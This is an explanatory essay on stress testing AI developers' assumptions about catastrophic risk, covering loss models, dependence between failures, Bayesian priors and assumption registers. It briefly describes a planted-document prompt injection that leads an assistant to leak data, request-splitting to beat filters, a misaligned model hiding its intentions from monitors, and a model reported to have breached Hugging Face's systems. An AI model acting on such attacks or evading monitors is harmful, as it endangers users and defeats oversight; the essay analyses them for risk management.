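# Stress Testing AI Developers' Assumptions About Catastrophic Risk

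## What is tested: severity, frequency and dependence

A stress test replaces the assumptions behind a risk estimate with adverse ones and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Banks run such tests on their loans and investments. Companies that build advanced AI models also rely on risk estimates, often unwritten, each time they decide to train or release a model, and a tester can stress test those estimates in much the same way.

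Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can write working attack code. It judges the release safe because it believes that serious misuse would be rare, that the harm would be limited, and that an incident would be unrelated to the other risks it runs. A tester asks whether the developer would still release the model if each belief were wrong. Misuse might be ten times as frequent as the developer expects. One incident might shut down a hospital network when the developer had expected it to affect a single firm. A trick that gets one attacker past the safeguards might get every attacker past them in the same month. If the developer would still release the model under all of these changes, its decision does not depend much on the beliefs. If one change would reverse the decision, the decision depends on the corresponding belief, and the developer should know what supports it.

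The beliefs tested are about frequency (how often an event is expected to happen), severity (how much harm it does, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit) and dependence (whether one risk or failure becomes more or less likely when another occurs).

### Risk as a list of scenarios

The standard definition of risk in safety engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two consultants who worked on nuclear plants. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each set of answers is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, written (s, p, x), and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Sorting the triplets by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario downwards produces a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability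 of suffering at least that much.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. The product gives only the average of the curve, not its shape. They also allowed x to have several parts, since deaths and lost property need not share a unit. This matters for AI developers because their worst scenarios involve deaths, while insurers' figures are in money.

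### The simplest loss model

The product survives because people who set prices and budgets need a total. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow the usual starting point from insurance, the compound Poisson process, and apply it to frontier AI. Let N be the number of harmful events in a year, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on the loss from each. The total loss for the year is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

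and if events arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the expected annual loss is

E[X] = λ × E[Z],

the rate times the mean loss per event. In an invented example, a developer expects one serious misuse event every fifty years (λ = 0.02) with a mean loss of $100 million. Its expected annual loss is $2 million, which a large company can ignore.

The formula holds only under conditions that Carpenter and colleagues state, and each is doubtful for AI. The rate has to stay constant, so that neither a quiet year nor a new model changes the odds for the next year. If better models and wider use instead doubled the rate each year, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, the chance of at least one event over the four years would be about 26%, compared with about 8% at a constant rate of 0.02.

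The losses must also be independent and come from one unchanging distribution. This implies that the fifth event is no worse on average than the first, even if attackers have learned from the first four and are using a model two generations newer. The mean loss may be hard to estimate if the distribution has a heavy tail, because rare, very large events then make up much of the total.

Frequency and severity must also be independent of each other. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, doubt that this holds for AI agents, meaning models that act through tools such as payment systems and code repositories. They adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the action reaches. They warn that these factors rise together under stress. The paper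 is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and the views are those of Nagaraj and Lee, not of the Federal Reserve, where both work.

A second invented calculation shows how much dependence between frequency and severity can matter. In nine years out of ten, the developer faces a rate of 0.01 and a mean loss of $50 million. In the tenth year, a new attack technique is circulating, the rate is 0.11 and the mean loss is $550 million. On average, the rate is still 0.02 and the severity is still $100 million, so a developer who multiplies the two averages gets $2 million. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.01 × $50 million plus 0.1 × 0.11 × $550 million, or $6.5 million.

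Dependence between separate risks is easier to miss because it does not change the expected loss. If a developer faces ten risks, each with a 1% chance per year of costing $1 billion, its expected annual loss is $100 million whether or not the risks are related. If they are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance of all ten is negligible. If one cause triggers all ten, the developer has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 billion at once. A developer that reports only an expected loss therefore discloses nothing about this kind of dependence. Nagaraj and Lee describe a likely source of it. Many agents running on the same underlying model share its faults, so adding more of them does not spread the risk. Safeguards can also fail together because of a shared fault, which engineers call common-cause failure.

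### Variability, missing knowledge and missing events

Even if the developer's rate of 0.02 were exactly right, nobody could predict whether an event would happen this year, just as nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin. This kind of uncertainty is called variability, and further study of the rate will not remove it. In practice, the developer is also uncertain about the rate itself, which might be 0.002 or 0.2. This second kind of uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and it shrinks as evidence comes in.

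*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) distinguishes frequency from probability. Frequency is how often something happens over repeated trials, real or imagined, and probability is the degree of confidence that the evidence warrants. For most purposes, Kaplan recommended combining them into a probability curve over the possible frequencies. An AI developer could then write something like "we are 90% confident that misuse causing over $1 billion in damage happens less than once in 200 years". An outsider can dispute the confidence level or the frequency in that sentence, whereas "the risk is low" is too vague to dispute.

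The curve can also change the answer. If the developer thinks annual rates of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 are equally likely, the middle value is 0.02 but the average is 0.074. At $100 million per event, the expected annual loss becomes $7.4 million, about 90% of it from the possibility that the rate is 0.2. Much of a stress test consists of taking such possibilities seriously. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that the uncertainty in AI comes largely from lack of knowledge. It points to the absence of historical data, outsiders' limited access to the models, and training that produces systems whose inner workings even the developers cannot fully explain.

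In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the events but cannot attach probabilities to them. A terrorist group using a model to build a biological weapon is one such event, because people can describe it but have no record from which to compute its rate. Carpenter and colleagues think the uncertainty about frontier AI is worse, because nobody has yet thought of some of the relevant events. They use John Kay and Mervyn King's term "radical uncertainty" for such situations, and they sort catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those still unimagined.

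Researchers disagree about whether the unimagined group can be quantified at all. One criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, was that its list of scenarios could not be trusted because such a list is always incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category for everything nobody had thought of and assigning it a probability, as they would for any scenario. They estimate that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the years of operation so far without such an event as the evidence. Carpenter and colleagues reply, in effect, that a probability needs an event that someone can describe, and that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the possible outcomes cannot be fully listed.

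The "other" line is still worth including, since leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, but it is much weaker for AI than for reactors. Kaplan and Garrick could draw on the operating years of many similar plants, while a frontier model may be in use for only months before its successor replaces it. In Kaplan's example of laboratory mice, if a hundred mice take a dose and none falls ill, the researcher can rule out a high rate of illness but cannot tell which low rate is correct. The Bayesian argument also covers only how often unimagined events occur, not how bad they would be, which matters more in a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink the category by writing scenarios systematically, so that people imagine more of these events and can at least try to estimate them.

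### Three kinds of stress test

A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption and records how the result changes. A scenario stress test specifies an adverse situation, in which several assumptions may change at once, and works out the consequences. A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable result and looks for the smallest or most plausible change in assumptions that would produce it.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose expected loss is $2 million a year, has said it will accept no more than $10 million. In a sensitivity analysis, the tester doubles the rate and gets $4 million, so the decision stands. In a scenario test, the tester assumes a year in which the new attack technique is circulating. With a rate of 0.11 and a mean loss of $550 million, the expected loss for that year is about $60 million, far over the limit. In a reverse test, the tester starts at $10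 million and works out which errors would produce it. A fivefold error in either the rate or the severity would be enough, but so would errors of about 2.2 times in both, if they were in the same direction. Two such errors are much easier to make than one fivefold error, and a tester who varied one number at a time would miss the combination.

In *Stress testing* (2026), the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, asks for scenarios that are severe but plausible. It accepts that some may need to depart from the historical record, for instance when the data contain no severe crisis, as is usually the case for AI catastrophes. Nagaraj and Lee regard the reverse test as the most important for AI agents because nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. Their argument has some merit, but the tester still searches backwards through causes that someone has put into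 the model, so the search will miss any cause that nobody imagined.

A bank's stress test commonly checks whether the bank holds enough capital to absorb the loss. This part of the practice does not carry over to AI developers. Capital can replace lost money, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that irreversible harm has no such buffer. A developer that fails the test has to change what it releases or how it protects those releases.

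All three tests examine beliefs about the harm an AI model could cause, whereas the testing that AI companies mostly publish examines the model itself. In red-teaming, people attack a model to find harmful behaviour, and in a capability evaluation, they measure how well it performs dangerous tasks, such as finding software flaws. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish hazard from risk. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on whether the traveller takes a rowboat or the *Queen Elizabeth*. Touzet and colleagues class model capabilities as hazards, so a capability score is one input to a risk model, along with who would misuse the AI model, against which targets and past which defences.

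The vocabulary in company documents can blur this distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' published safety policies, quotes the chip maker NVIDIA's promise that its models "will be stress-tested against extreme but plausible scenarios". NVIDIA is describing a test of the model. The raters gave the company 10% for how it feeds red-teaming results back into its risk analysis, and recommended that any new risk found by open-ended red-teaming should lead to new risk modelling in the other areas it affects.

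### Who does the work, and in what order

Touzet and colleagues set out a division of labour in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. They leave the limits to policymakers because how much risk a society should bear is not a technical question.

Under American banking guidance, as Nagaraj and Lee summarise it, anyone who challenges a model needs the competence to find flaws, the incentive to look for them, and the influence to get something done about them. Few parties in AI have all three. The developer's staff know the system best but have the least incentive to conclude that a launch should be delayed. An independent evaluator is freer to report bad news but sees only what the developer shows. A regulator can have influence by law but may lack the staff.

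Insurers have money at stake and some experience estimating losses from events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce an exercise from the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which specified a street corner in Atlanta, a car bomb carrying radioactive caesium and the wind direction, and asked insurers for their likely losses. For AI, they propose that one team write such scenarios and that underwriters separately estimate the probabilities and damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, calls for each scenario to include a probable maximum loss and the size of loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Insurers need these figures to manage their capital and buy reinsurance, so their commercial interest is in the losses their policies cover. Their estimates may leave out harm beyond the policy limit or to people with no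 claim.

The order of the steps matters, because a developer that has already seen the result can choose assumptions to suit it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk-management standards commonly set the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk before anyone analyses a particular risk. In a stress test, the developer likewise starts by writing down what it assumes and what result it would refuse to accept. Analysts check how far past losses bear on those assumptions, then build scenarios for events that have never happened, estimate the frequency and severity of each, and test whether the risks and safeguards could fail together. After that, the tester runs the adverse cases and the developer acts on the outcome. Outsiders check the work, for which they need to see the developer's probability and severity figures and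 the reasons for them.

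## Writing down what the developer assumes

A developer's assumptions about catastrophe are usually scattered across documents it wrote for other purposes. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangers the company watches for and what it will do about them. A system card gives the test results for a single model. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some companies also keep internal risk reports. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

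None of these documents has to list the developer's assumptions, so the tester has to extract them. The tester can start from the decision ("we can release this model"), ask what would have to be true for it to be right, and look for the sentence in which the developer commits itself to each answer. The tester then copies the number from that sentence or, if it contains only an adjective, copies the adjective and leaves the number blank.

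OpenAI's framework is good practice material because it lists claims that could justify releasing a dangerous model despite malicious users. One is that these users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals). Another is that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A third is that the people with access will not misuse the model. The monitoring claim depends on an unstated assumption about severity, because monitoring works only if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to step in. An attacker who needs a single answer from the model already has it by the time anyone closes the account. The access claim is an assumption about frequency. A developer that relies on both refusals and monitoring also makes an assumption about dependence, which is that the trick that beats one will not beat the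 other.

### Numbers, adjectives and blanks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets passages from companies' frameworks side by side. At the end of 2025, it covered twelve companies. Nine of them used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

A version of Anthropic's policy, replaced in February 2026, set its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use them. The threshold describes the attacker but gives no number of deaths or rate of attack. Google DeepMind's equivalent is closer to a risk estimate, because a model crosses it if the help it gives attackers produces additional "expected harm at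 severe scale". Expected harm combines frequency and severity, so anyone applying the threshold needs to estimate both, but the threshold gives no figure for either.

OpenAI gives a number for severity but not for frequency. Alongside its High threshold for biological and chemical ability, it describes the danger as "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups. A tester would want to know the frequency before the increase and what OpenAI estimates it would be afterwards.

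Ratings such as "low" need care because the same word can describe different things. In the Microsoft framework that METR quotes, a model rates "low" for CBRN weapons if it does not answer questions on the subject or only repeats public information. This rating describes the model's answers, but a hurried reader could think it means an attack is unlikely. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025 because the two levels had no operational role.

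Some assumptions are not written in any document. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that most current methods of assessing AI risk assume that harms are uncommon, that they are obvious when they occur, and that developers can patch them once they appear. The last assumption is the most dangerous for catastrophic risk, because a harm such as a pandemic can't be patched once it has started. The paper also uses the term "unknown knowns" for risks that people in an organisation understand implicitly but that its tests overlook. Extracting a developer's assumptions should therefore include interviewing staff, because an engineer may know that a filter fails on long documents but never have had a reason to write it down.

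### Fifty deaths or thousands

A developer first has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly to comply. The risks it covers include those of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold.

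The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes practice among members of the Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum found that AI developers have no standard numerical definition, though it gives a rough scale for economic damage and cites the British government's risk register for comparison.

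| Source of the definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Members' frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them | Severe harm to "many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum cites it | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |

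OpenAI therefore works with two definitions that differ by a factor of at least 40 in people harmed and 200 in money lost, if "thousands" means two thousand or more and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a region's hospitals, causing 80 deaths and $3 billion in losses. A tester using the Californian definition has to model that attack. The attack falls far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework's definition, so a tester using that one would spend the time on pandemics and attacks on whole power grids instead. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many smaller harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

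The choice can remove a whole subject from the test. In 2025 OpenAI left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework because its risks did not fit the criteria, including the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, which must also satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has four risk categories, including "harmful manipulation". OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory.

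If one jailbreak lets a hundred criminals each steal $50 million, the total is $5 billion, but no single theft comes near $1 billion. Because the definition refers to a "single incident", it covers these thefts only if the developer treats them as one incident with a common cause. A developer that counts them separately has assumed, before any test begins, that they are independent.

A frequency estimate made for one definition cannot simply be carried over to another. Suppose that, among incidents costing more than $1 billion, the share costing more than x billion is

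P(L > x) = (1/x)^α,

where L is the loss in billions of dollars and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, one such incident in 40,000 passes $200 billion. With α = 1 it is one in 200, and with α = 0.5 about one in 14. These values of α are invented, but they show that a developer moving from one definition to the other has to state what it believes about the tail.

The developer also has to decide what baseline to compare the risk with. OpenAI measures a model's biological help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. The alternative is a moving baseline, which counts only the risk a new model adds to that from models already on the market. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one may allow "risk creep". If each new model raises the rate of attacks by only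 10% over the one before, ten releases raise it to about 2.6 times the original rate, although no single release looks alarming.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave a model its Critical rating for cybersecurity for the first time. The rating means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown.

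These figures are evidence of ability, but they don't show who would attack, how often, against what, or with what damage. An exploit could do a great deal of harm if a criminal group has it before the flaw is fixed, but it does little once everyone has patched. OpenAI said it was sending its critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed fixes.

A model with the same capability rating can pose very different risks depending on how many hostile users have access to it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each hostile user has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a loss above $1 billion. If vetting mistakenly admits five such users, the chance of such a loss is about 0.005% a year. If an open release admits 2,000 of them, the chance is about 2%.

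Touzet and colleagues use capability scores as inputs to a risk model. They object that analyses based on capability do not estimate harm and its likelihood, which someone deciding on a release needs to know. The European code, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires risk tiers based on model capabilities and makes risk estimates an optional addition.

There is still a reasonable case for thresholds. A developer can measure a model's abilities before anything has gone wrong, but it cannot observe the rate of attacks that nobody has attempted yet. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum values the "if-then" structure, which commits a developer to act once a trigger is met, even if the risk has not materialised. Google DeepMind also derives its thresholds by analysing how a model could cause severe harm and looking for the minimum abilities that each path to harm would require.

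That derivation still depends on the belief that a model below the threshold adds too little danger to need the extra safeguards. A tester can write this belief down and challenge it. For example, many weak attackers with modest help might together cause more harm than the few strong ones the developer had in mind. The developer also assumes that it has measured the model's abilities accurately. OpenAI treats any one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out, in effect adopting the adverse assumption.

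### Safety cases and their defeaters

OpenAI tightened its procedures after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company lists safety cases among its new processes. A safety case is a better source of assumptions than most company documents because each claim in it is supposed to rest on stated evidence and on further claims. A tester can trace the argument from claim to claim and note every assumption the developer asks the reader to accept.

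Such an argument, though, is meant to justify the claim that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, and Touzet and colleagues point out that this does not involve listing every scenario or estimating how likely and how severe each would be. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a developer who wants a manageable argument may define the setting too narrowly. A case for a chatbot might be sound but not cover the same model once a customer has connected it to a laboratory's ordering system. Wisakanto and colleagues also regard the structure as brittle, since one false claim can invalidate the conclusion.

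Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good one includes its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the claim "the filter stops requests for attack code", one defeater is "an attacker splits the request into harmless-looking parts". Writing this down shows that the developer needs evidence that the filter handles split requests. Under its governance framework, OpenAI similarly documents a justification when it accepts a risk, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

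How much this reply achieves depends on the argument's top claim. If that claim is "nobody can use this model to cause severe harm", then "they could do it in a way we have not listed" is a legitimate defeater, and the developer has to show that somebody has searched for other ways. If the claim is only that the filter blocks known jailbreaks, an unlisted path to harm does not contradict it and may never come up. Defeaters can therefore partly substitute for a risk model, but they do not estimate how often harm would occur or how severe it would be, and somebody still has to search for the unlisted paths.

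### Searching for hazards and recording the reasons

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment for that search. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use it to estimate how likely and how damaging different accident sequences are. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, as a reactor has pumps and valves, so they divide it by "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, permissions and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of the world it can affect. They split each category through several levels, down to individual hazards.

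Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways. In a bottleneck analysis, they hold every other aspect fixed and ask what new harm would be possible if this one reached its highest plausible level. For example, an assessor might suppose that a model has every permission a customer could give it but reasons no better than it does now. In a competence-incompetence analysis, they look for harm from the system succeeding at something nobody wanted, as well as from failing at something people did want. Ordinary accuracy tests detect many of the failures, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from unwanted success. A system can also do both at once, as when it competently carries out a plan whose side effects it has failed to understand.

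The remaining technique is to examine how aspects interact. Skill in logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network may each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. Assessors go through the aspects in pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly with larger groups. Twenty aspects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from known and imagined threats.

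Assessors write the documentation in the next stage, as they trace each hazard to the harm it could cause. For every significant step by which the risk spreads, they record how they judged it, what evidence they had or lacked, and why they reached their conclusion. They rate likelihood and severity in broad bands. In one worked example, an assistant draws on a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. Later, while answering an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider.

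A developer who considers this unlikely must be assuming something, perhaps that staff check new documents, that the assistant treats retrieved text as information and never as instructions, or that a person approves outgoing messages. Recording the reason at each step lets readers see each assumption separately, whereas a single rating of "low" for the whole chain would hide them.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". This seems the right choice for a first pass, but their lowest-level hazards are only illustrations, so assessors have to add the hazards specific to the system.

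### The assumption register

A long trail of reasoning is hard to test directly, so the tester can copy the assumptions the decision depends on into a register, one per row. The invented example below continues the case of the developer whose model can write attack code.

| Claim | Number or range | Evidence | Owner | What would refute it | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity:** a serious misuse incident costs $100 million on average | $30 million to $1 billion | Costs of past attacks on single firms | Head of risk | One flaw spreads an attack, or a near miss, to ten or more organisations | 31 May 2027 |
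| **Frequency:** serious misuse happens once in 50 years | 0.002 to 0.2 a year | Three specialists' estimates; eight months of use without an incident | Head of threat intelligence | One serious incident, or five near misses in three months | 28 February 2027 |
| **Safeguard reliability:** the filter blocks 99% of requests for attack code | 95% to 99.5% | 20 of 2,000 red-team requests got through | Head of safeguards | Any technique that gets through more than 5% of the time | Any change to the model or filter, or 31 January 2027 |
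| **Independence:** monitoring catches 90% of the requests that the filter misses | 40% to 95% | None; staff tested the filter and the monitoring separately | Security lead outside the safeguards team | More than 20% of requests that beat the filter also escape monitoring | 31 January 2027 |
| **Speed of capability growth:** no model will reach the next capability threshold before June 2027 | 70% to 95% confidence | Scores of the last four models | Head of evaluations | A model in training reaches the threshold score, or new tools lift the current model to it | Start of the next large training run, or 31 March 2027 |

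The evidence column should describe the evidence that exists, or say "none" if there isn't any. It should also let a reader see how weak some evidence is. For example, eight months without an incident provides little reassurance, because even at 0.2 incidents a year, the top of the frequency range, the developer would have had about an 88% chance of seeing none in that time.

For rare events, the refutation column has to include something the developer might observe before a catastrophe. If the assumption is about frequency, the column can list near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but did not. The developer should decide beforehand how many near misses would refute the assumption, because once several have happened it will be tempting to explain each one away.

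The independence row is usually the hardest to extract because developers tend to imply the claim rather than state it. OpenAI writes of its layers of protection that "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm". To make this testable, the tester restates it as the probability that the next layer works given that the previous one has failed. In the invented register, 1% of requests get past the filter and monitoring misses 10% of those, so one request in 1,000 gets past both. If monitoring catches only 40%, the bottom of the range, six in 1,000 do. OpenAI's own account suggests that the two layers of alignment and monitoring could fail from a shared cause. Its monitors work better when a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, so a misaligned model that had learned to conceal them could also escape monitoring.

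An owner is a named person who has to answer for the claim and update it. In the example, the owner of the independence row works outside the safeguards team, because the people who built both layers have the most reason to believe that the layers fail separately.

Expiry dates matter because assumptions about AI go out of date quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework again before any model reached it. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI rated Astra Critical the following month. The 2025 statement specified an event that should prompt a revision. A register would also have required a date by which somebody had to check whether that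 event was near, and the statement set none.

### What developers have published

A full public test would give the developer's figures for severity and for dependence between events, replace them with worse ones, and report whether the decision to release still held. The published work that Touzet and colleagues surveyed in December 2025 mostly fell far short of this. Attempts to estimate risk largely measured capability, and the literature that did quantify risk tended to neglect dependence. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, said their risk estimates were mainly qualitative and that the numerical ones often came from experts' judgement.

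OpenAI has since gone somewhat further in its governance framework, where it says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The chapter on risk assessment contains capability tiers and the 50-death and $1 billion definition, but none of the resulting estimates. An outsider could learn from it what level of harm OpenAI treats as severe, but not how often OpenAI expects such harm or how likely it thinks its safeguards are to fail together.

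## Checking what past losses can support

The register's evidence column is easiest to fill where records of past losses exist. Insurers have long used such records to price cover for fires and car crashes, and they now do the same for attacks on company networks. Their method needs many events of roughly the same kind. A tester who understands the method can see which of a developer's figures it could support.

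### From claims to a loss model

Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, uses the insurers' method to price software subscriptions. The analyst first fits a distribution to the number of events per year. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the counts vary more than this, the analyst can use a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for the extra variation. The analyst then fits a distribution to the size of each loss. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell shape, often suits ordinary losses, while a Pareto curve suits the largest ones because it falls away more slowly.

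The analyst then uses a computer to simulate perhaps 100,000 imaginary years. For each year, the computer draws a number of events, draws a loss for each event, and adds up the losses. The 1,000th largest total is the annual loss reached or exceeded in 1% of the simulated years. When the tail is heavy, the average of the 1,000 largest totals is more useful, because the 1,000th largest doesn't show how large the other 999 are.

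Cyber insurance has enough claims for this. According to IT-Online's *Cyber insurance claims stabilise, but challenges becoming more sophisticated* (2025), the corporate insurer Allianz Commercial expected about 700 cyber claims in 2025. If the counts were Poisson, they would fall within about 7% of their average in 19 years out of 20, so a single year would give a fairly good estimate of the rate. Claim sizes were much less stable. In the first half of 2025, claim severity fell by more than 50% and the number of large claims by about 30%, which Allianz attributed to large companies' spending on security. A severity curve fitted to the previous year's claims would have overstated severity by a factor of about two.

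For an AI catastrophe, the analyst has no past events or losses from which to estimate frequency or severity. Simulation cannot make up for this, because 100,000 simulated years contain no more evidence than the few real years they are based on. Even the smaller AI losses may be too varied to pool. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body, points out that a risk pool should contain similar cases, whereas AI losses range from medical misdiagnoses to copyright claims. Jia, Eling and Wang expect that there will be enough losses to estimate frequency in the medium term. Until then they recommend simulation-based modelling, which is sound only if the inputs come from something other than loss records.

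### Four years without a catastrophe

A record with no events still contains some information. If events arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following year would be 53%. The developer in the invented register claims a rate of one in 50 years and would need about 150 years without a catastrophe to support it this way. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 such years.

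Pooling the records of several companies helps less than it seems to. Ten developers with four clean years each have 40 company-years between them, which lowers the bound to 0.075 per company. But the public is exposed to all ten at once, so the bound on its total risk is ten times that, or 0.75, the same as for a single company with four clean years.

The bound means that a rate above 0.75 would produce four clean years less than 5% of the time. This can be mistaken for a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.75, but calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible rates before anyone looks at the record.

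For event rates, analysts often use a gamma distribution as the prior because the arithmetic is simple. If the prior has shape a and rate b, and the record contains k events in n years, the mean estimate afterwards is

(a + k) / (b + n).

The prior thus works roughly like earlier data, where a is the number of events and b is the number of years observed. An analyst who wants the prior to carry little weight might choose the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. After four years without a catastrophe, this analyst's mean rate is 0.5/4, or 0.125 a year. A colleague who believes that catastrophes are very rare might choose a = 1 and b = 1,000, which gives 1/1,004, or about 0.001 a year. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 125, although both have handled the data correctly.

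| Clean years | 95% upper bound | Mean rate, Jeffreys prior | Mean rate, gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.0010 |
| 40 | 0.075 | 0.0125 | 0.00096 |
| 400 | 0.0075 | 0.00125 | 0.00071 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.00017 | 0.00025 |

The two analysts' estimates come within a factor of two only after about 330 years without a catastrophe. Until then, a very low rate quoted by a developer mostly reflects its prior, and the tester should ask what evidence justifies giving that prior as much weight as 1,000 years of observation. The tester can also ask what the developer would believe if a catastrophe happened in the fifth year. The first analyst's estimate would rise to 0.3 a year. The second analyst's would rise only to about one in 500 years, even though the chance of any catastrophe within five years was just 0.5% under that analyst's prior. A developer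 that finds this reaction absurd does not believe the prior it wrote down.

### When a clean year counts for less

The calculation so far has assumed the same risk every year. If use of a model instead doubles each year and the risk rises in proportion, the four years contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of exposure, a total of 15. The upper bound is then 3/15, or 0.2 expected events per unit. The fifth year contains 16 units, so its upper bound is 3.2 expected events, more than four times the figure from the simple rule.

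When models gain new abilities, the early years of a loss record can become almost worthless as evidence. In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, an article for actuaries, Weiss reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded at 73% of them. If a catastrophe requires such skill, the years without one before that date are evidence only about models that could not have caused it. By November 2026 the relevant record was at most 19 months long, and a record of that length with no catastrophes is consistent with a rate of up to 1.9 a year.

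A more optimistic developer can reply that defences have improved too. The fall in Allianz's claims supports this for ordinary attacks on large firms. But the reply is about how the rate has changed, so it needs its own row in the register.

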